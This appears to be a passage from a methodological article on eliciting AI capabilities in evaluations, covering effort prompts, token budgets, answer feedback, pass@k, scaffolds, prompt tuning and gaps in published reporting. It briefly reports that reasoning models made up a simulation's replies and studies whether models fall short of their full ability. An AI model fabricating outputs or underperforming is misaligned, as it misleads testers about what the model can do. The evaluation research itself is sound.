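Suppose random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's skills would produce 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its skills, whatever their level.

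Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. These results contradict the idea that models always try their hardest, but support the narrower claim that encouragement is a weak way to improve their performance. The study covered only models from April 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically because these often made up the simulation's replies.

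Some of the Bergamo tasks also leave room for extra work. A model could count the zeros in each row of the table separately, or check a finished Sudoku against the rules before answering. Researchers could run both tasks with each of four prompts: the original control, a promise of pay, a strong appeal for effort and an instruction to check each row. They could then record the number of tokens used as well as the score. The instruction to check each row would be the most likely to work as a positive control, because it specifies the extra work. The token limit would have to be well above 2,048 to allow longer reasoning.

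In tests of writing, an appeal for effort changed the judges' verdicts far more than any promised outcome did, so two laboratories could rank the same models differently if only one of them asked for the best possible essay. A plain control prompt omits this appeal, and anyone looking for the best attainable score on a writing task should try adding it.

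## Token budgets, repeated attempts and optimised prompts

Besides wording the prompt, a tester has to choose other settings, such as how many tokens a model may use, how many answers it may submit and what tools it gets. Researchers who compare prompts usually hold these settings fixed, so their comparisons can't show how much the settings matter.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the settings and kept the models and tasks the same. Inference compute is the computing a trained model does while it answers, roughly measured in tokens. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, suspected that many low scores come from models running out of tokens on problems they could solve.

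### Five tests with larger budgets

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted every task ten times. Five of those runs included feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the other five did not.

The token budget covered everything a model read and wrote, including hidden reasoning. A model that works in many steps rereads earlier text at each one, so the total grows quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming jobs, 250 steps come to about 16 million tokens. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row.

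The table compares scores at the largest budget that testers usually allow with scores at the much larger budgets in this experiment.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
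| TerminalBench (jobs at a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, which measure how much the gains varied across models and feedback conditions, not margins of error. On the first two tests they are nearly as large as the gains. A run could not lose credit as it went on, so no gain was negative, and on each of these tests at least one model must have gained more than 20 points while others gained much less. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so its average gain is about one and a half problems.

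The budgets also grew by very different factors. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam rose 78-fold, while TerminalBench's rose by little more than a third. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget gives about 12 points per tenfold increase for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The conversion is crude because the curves bend, but it suggests that TerminalBench scores rose little mostly because the budget grew little. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the budget limit.

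The HealthBench result is harder to explain. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that its questions may depend on knowledge that extra work can't supply, that the automatic marking may not register further improvement, or that their set-up may not have suited the test.

A low token budget can also make generations of models look more alike than they are. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving with fewer tokens than most of the later ones. The researchers also reanalysed data from two hacking tests. On one, a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

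### Telling a model whether its answer is right

In the runs without feedback, a model that submitted an answer saw only "Your answer has been saved". In the runs with feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct (or given a partial score on HealthBench), and the run ended once it submitted a fully correct answer.

The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam. The published gains imply that models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission in both conditions. Further submissions raised that to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Telling models that an answer was wrong led them to try others, and they needed 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit.

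Feedback changes what the score measures because the model no longer has to pick the right answer by itself, as it does when it can answer only once. If a question asks which of ten chemical elements has a certain property, a model that knows nothing about the subject can try all ten and finish with a correct answer. The researchers reduced this problem by removing multiple-choice questions, but a model can still work through a short list of plausible names or numbers. A score with feedback therefore measures how well the model searches when something else checks its answers.

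Some real tasks come with a way to check answers. A programmer can run tests after every change, and a mathematician can use software that verifies formal proofs. For these tasks, a score measured with feedback may be more realistic than one measured without it. It may be less realistic for medical questions, because a patient usually can't tell a model that its first four answers were wrong.

Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because a run counted as correct if any of its submissions was right. A model that submitted 12 and then 15 got credit if the correct answer was 12, although a user would probably have acted on 15. McFadyen and colleagues also scored these runs by the first or last submission alone. That lowered the results on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where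 models that found a correct solution kept it.

Feedback mattered less on the other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, a significant difference. On the remaining three, feedback added 2 to 4 points to the gain from resubmitting, which could have been due to chance.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester can also divide a budget among several separate attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Researchers call this score pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

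pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%, so reporting only pass@10 could badly mislead someone who plans to ask once.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
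| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Short runs worked well on the two question-and-answer tests. The other tests require a model to build something over many steps, and on those, ten runs outperformed a single run only near the top of the budget range. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run.

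The large gain on HealthBench should be treated with some caution. The test scores each reply from 0 to 1, and for this comparison the researchers counted any score above the median, 0.38, as a success. When scores vary around a pass mark, the best of ten replies will often exceed it even if the typical reply has not improved. A language model marked the replies on both question-and-answer tests, but a separate check found that its mistakes did not explain the gains.

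### What the Bergamo token limit may have hidden

Belotti and colleagues allowed 2,048 output tokens per answer, including hidden reasoning, and 120 seconds. An answer that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. For comparison, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time they called a model, nearly eight times the whole Bergamo allowance. (Their multi-million-token budgets aren't comparable with it, because those also count text the model reads.)

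A token limit could produce the same low score under every prompt. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to solve a Sudoku and the limit cuts it off halfway, it will fail whether the prompt offers $0.50, rules out payment or doesn't mention money. The experiment would then record a zero for all five prompts, which would look like evidence that wording has no effect.

The published accuracies contain a pattern of this kind. Six OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini set to high effort) got every Sudoku and every counting problem wrong under all five prompts, across 1,200 runs. The same models were nearly perfect at adding numbers and finding pairs.

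If each of the table's 150 cells is equally likely to hold a zero or a one, a model that always answered 75 zeros would be right about 6.5% of the time, or in about 39 of these models' 600 counting runs. If the six models had only been reading the table badly, they should have got some runs right by chance. They got none right, which suggests that most of the runs never produced a usable answer.

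The costs are also consistent with many of the harder GPT-5 and o3 runs reaching 2,048 output tokens. GPT-5's 160 runs under the control prompt cost $1.97, and its output tokens cost $10 per million, so it averaged at most 1,230 output tokens per run. The same calculation gives at most 1,170 for o3, compared with 700 for GPT-5.4 and 610 for GPT-5.2, both of which solved most of their Sudokus. These are averages across eight tasks, several of them very easy, so the harder runs could have been much longer.

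Google's models had similar results on Sudoku. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for first overall under the control prompt, solved 8 of 100 puzzles across the five prompts, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash solved 44. A stronger model that reasons for longer could easily do worse under a tight token limit.

None of this proves that the token limit was the cause. The time limit, or replies that the software could not parse, would look the same in the accuracy tables. Neither the paper nor the project page gives the number of answers that ran out of tokens. The data are public, so counting the runs that stopped at 2,048 tokens should be easy, and it would be more useful than further analysis of the averages.

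The limit also weakens the evidence when a model finishes only some of its answers. As with the Wharton email, replies without a usable answer shrink the measured effect of any real change in accuracy. Suppose a model finishes 40% of its Sudokus and gets 90% of those right, for a score of 36%. If a promise of money raised the 90% to 95%, the score would rise by only 2 points. The promise could even appear to do harm if it led the model to check its work and write 2,100 tokens instead of 1,900, because a correct answer would then pass the limit and be scored as wrong.

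Belotti and colleagues found no clear relationship between average token use and accuracy across the 23 models, and conclude that token count is a poor guide to the quality of effort. The token limit makes that comparison unreliable, because the models that write the most are also the most likely to be cut off.

The token limit may also have exaggerated progress between generations. Average accuracy rose 21 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about three-quarters of that rise came from Sudoku and counting, where GPT-5 scored zero. Some of the improvement could come from greater skill and some from shorter reasoning. Running both models with a limit of 20,000 tokens would separate the two effects.

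### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for organisations that test models. Its *Best Practice* recommends always marking every model's answers by the same criteria. Under this guidance, testers who want to compare performance under given conditions should also give every model the same prompt and settings, while those who want to know what a model is capable of should look for conditions in which it does well.

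The document takes three principles from NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be reasonable. These principles can conflict. For example, a company choosing a model for customer service may learn more from testing it with the company's own long, untidy prompt than with a neutral one, but nobody else could compare their results with the company's.

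Testing two models with the same fixed prompt under the same conditions keeps unequal effort by the testers from affecting the comparison, which tuning can't guarantee. If a laboratory spends a month improving the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra work. A fixed prompt also leaves less room for choosing a set-up after seeing the results. It may suit some models better than others, but readers can see the prompt and judge that.

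The case for tuning is that a failure under one prompt may be very weak evidence of inability. GPT-5's zeros on Sudoku are an example. A tester who read the replies and found that they stopped mid-sentence would raise the token limit before reporting that GPT-5 can't solve a 6 × 6 puzzle. The AI Security Institute's protocol includes this kind of repair as part of finding and fixing "egregious failures". It also covers tools, prompts that ask a model to break a task into parts, and choosing the best of several replies. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

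When testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, underestimating its ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. But the best attainable score depends on who is using the model. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, expertise and access to computing power. An amateur with a chat window won't get the result that a specialist team gets from several copies of a model working together, so testers should say which kind of user their set-up is meant to represent.

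The main risk of tuning is overfitting, in which a prompt becomes suited to the test questions and loses its advantage on new ones. EmotionPrompt's best-sentence scores were vulnerable to the same problem. To avoid this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

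When a test is small, using some of its questions for tuning leaves too few for a precise final score. Only about 40 to 60 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would be left. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error would be 12 to 14 points, compared with about 6 with all 198. A real gain of 5 points from a tuned prompt could easily go unnoticed. The guidance allows for different proportions, and on a small test it may be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 198 for the final score.

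Testers can meet both aims by reporting one score from the fixed prompt and another after tuning, provided that every model gets the same amount of tuning. The tuning procedure should be fixed, for example at 30 candidate prompts and a set number of tokens per model, but the resulting prompts can differ. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting each model's score against the tokens it used, over the same wide range for every model. Readers can then see how models perform at the small budgets relevant to low-cost use and the large ones available to well-funded attackers.

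### Scaffolds on GAIA

A model that works in several steps needs a program around it, called a scaffold, to pass on instructions, run tools and decide when to stop. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks such as finding facts online and reading files.

In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, the model writes a full plan before it gets any tools, then carries out the plan under a fresh prompt. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor that does each part and a rater that reviews it. Five models tried each question three times with each scaffold.

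The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, where its best scaffold beat its worst by 28 points. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a bug in the connection to the model, and the bug mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If the failed runs count as wrong, the gap is 14 points. Counting them as wrong unfairly penalises the affected scaffolds, but excluding them could change the mix of questions in those scaffolds' favour.

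Among the other models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder level, with failed runs counted as wrong, was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The smallest gaps are weak evidence that the scaffold had any effect. A best-minus-worst gap can't be negative, so chance alone would produce a positive gap on average even if the three scaffolds were equally good. If each accuracy had an independent standard error of 3 points, that average would be about 5 points.

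Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The opposite happened among Anthropic's models on the harder level, where Opus gained most from the elaborate scaffolds when failed runs were excluded. Gemini did best with the scaffold that planned first, and that pairing was also the cheapest in the experiment. A single fixed scaffold would therefore have favoured some models over others.

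Two features of the design limit these conclusions. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the differences may come from the tools. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan might help less when the model already reasons before acting.

Unequal effort is a problem in published work. According to Starace, in its study of how long a task AI can complete, the evaluation organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace also cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

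Rankings may depend less on the scaffold than scores do. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight tests, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the order of the results stable. If that holds generally, one fixed scaffold could be enough to rank models but still give a poor estimate of what any of them can do.

### What published papers leave out

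Readers can allow for a low token budget or a weak scaffold only if they know about it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was on or off.

They also measured how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time, using an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart.

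The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave test dates, and the researchers had to estimate the dates for most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The estimated dates may be too late, which would make models look more outdated than they were, or researchers who record the date may also take more care to test recent models.

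Gringras and Salahshoor call the lag a "publication elicitation gap", but the index compares models and doesn't measure how well they were prompted. A paper could test the best model with a terrible prompt and still have a gap of zero. The figures on reporting are more relevant to elicitation, although they can't show whether better settings would have changed a paper's findings. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

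### Averaging over many prompts

A tester who doesn't want to rely on one prompt, or to tune one, can write ten or twenty reasonable versions, run them all, and report the average score and the spread. MMLU-Pro, a 2024 paper, did something like this with 24 styles of prompt.

Averaging over several prompts need not take more model calls. An experiment that asks each question 20 times under one prompt could instead ask it once under each of 20 prompts. The average still smooths out random variation between runs, and the result no longer depends on the wording of a single prompt.

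How much averaging over prompts helps depends on the purpose. Suppose accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing one prompt at random adds an error of 2 points, and averaging over ten reduces that to 0.6. But on a 198-question test with accuracy near 70%, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 3.3 points, which adding prompts does not reduce. The total error falls only from 3.8 to 3.3 points. Averaging helps more when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the error from the questions cancels out.

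The average also depends on which prompts count as reasonable. If a model scores 70% with nine prompts and 20% with a tenth, its average is 65%, a score it doesn't get with any of them. Two models could both average 72% even if one scores between 71% and 73% with every prompt and the other scores 78% with most prompts and much lower with one. A report should therefore give the score for each prompt as well as the average, and the tester should choose the prompts before seeing any results.

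A wide spread in scores needs investigating, because the marking program may be failing to count some replies. The model told that it was drunk, for example, gave replies without an answer letter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reading transcripts for formatting errors, misunderstood instructions and subtle refusals, and checking automatic marks against human ones. Testers can also re-mark the same replies with a more forgiving program. If the spread shrinks, the original marking caused part of it.

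Recent studies suggest that both explanations are sometimes right. Gringras's 2026 study of safety tests, as summarised by Starace, found that scaffolds had only small effects when the evaluation format stayed the same. This fits the view that format causes much of the apparent sensitivity, though safety scores may behave differently from accuracy. By contrast, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that prompt formatting, random seeds, sampling settings and even hardware could change which models ranked highest.

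Missing answers can't explain every case, since personas lowered MMLU scores in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which didn't mark written replies. Repeating such a test with the answer options shuffled would help to show whether a model had lost access to knowledge or only favoured one letter.

### Comparing wording with other settings

The five Bergamo prompts differed by 0.5 points on average, a larger token budget added about 12 points on two tests, and a change of scaffold moved Opus 4.7 by 14 or 28 points. The wording figure is an average over 23 models and includes many results that could not rise any further, while the scaffold figure is the gap between best and worst for the single model with the largest difference. The two figures therefore don't show that scaffolds matter 30 or 60 times as much as wording.

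Choosing the Bergamo figure in the same way can reverse the ranking. GPT-5.2's accuracy on distorted text varied by 55 points across the five prompts. That figure probably overstates the true effect, as does any result picked for being the largest.

The tasks differ too. More tokens can't help a model that already adds three numbers perfectly, and a scaffold for browsing the web doesn't help with a 6 × 6 Sudoku. The size of an effect on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its size on another.

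A fair comparison would vary wording and token budget in the same experiment, with the same models and problems. Researchers could run the Bergamo Sudoku and zero-counting tasks under all five prompts, with limits of 2,048 and 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5, at the prices Belotti and colleagues paid, the output for 20 runs of each combination of task and prompt at the higher limit would cost at most $40. If scores rose above zero, the experiment would also be the first real test of whether promising money makes a difference on those tasks.
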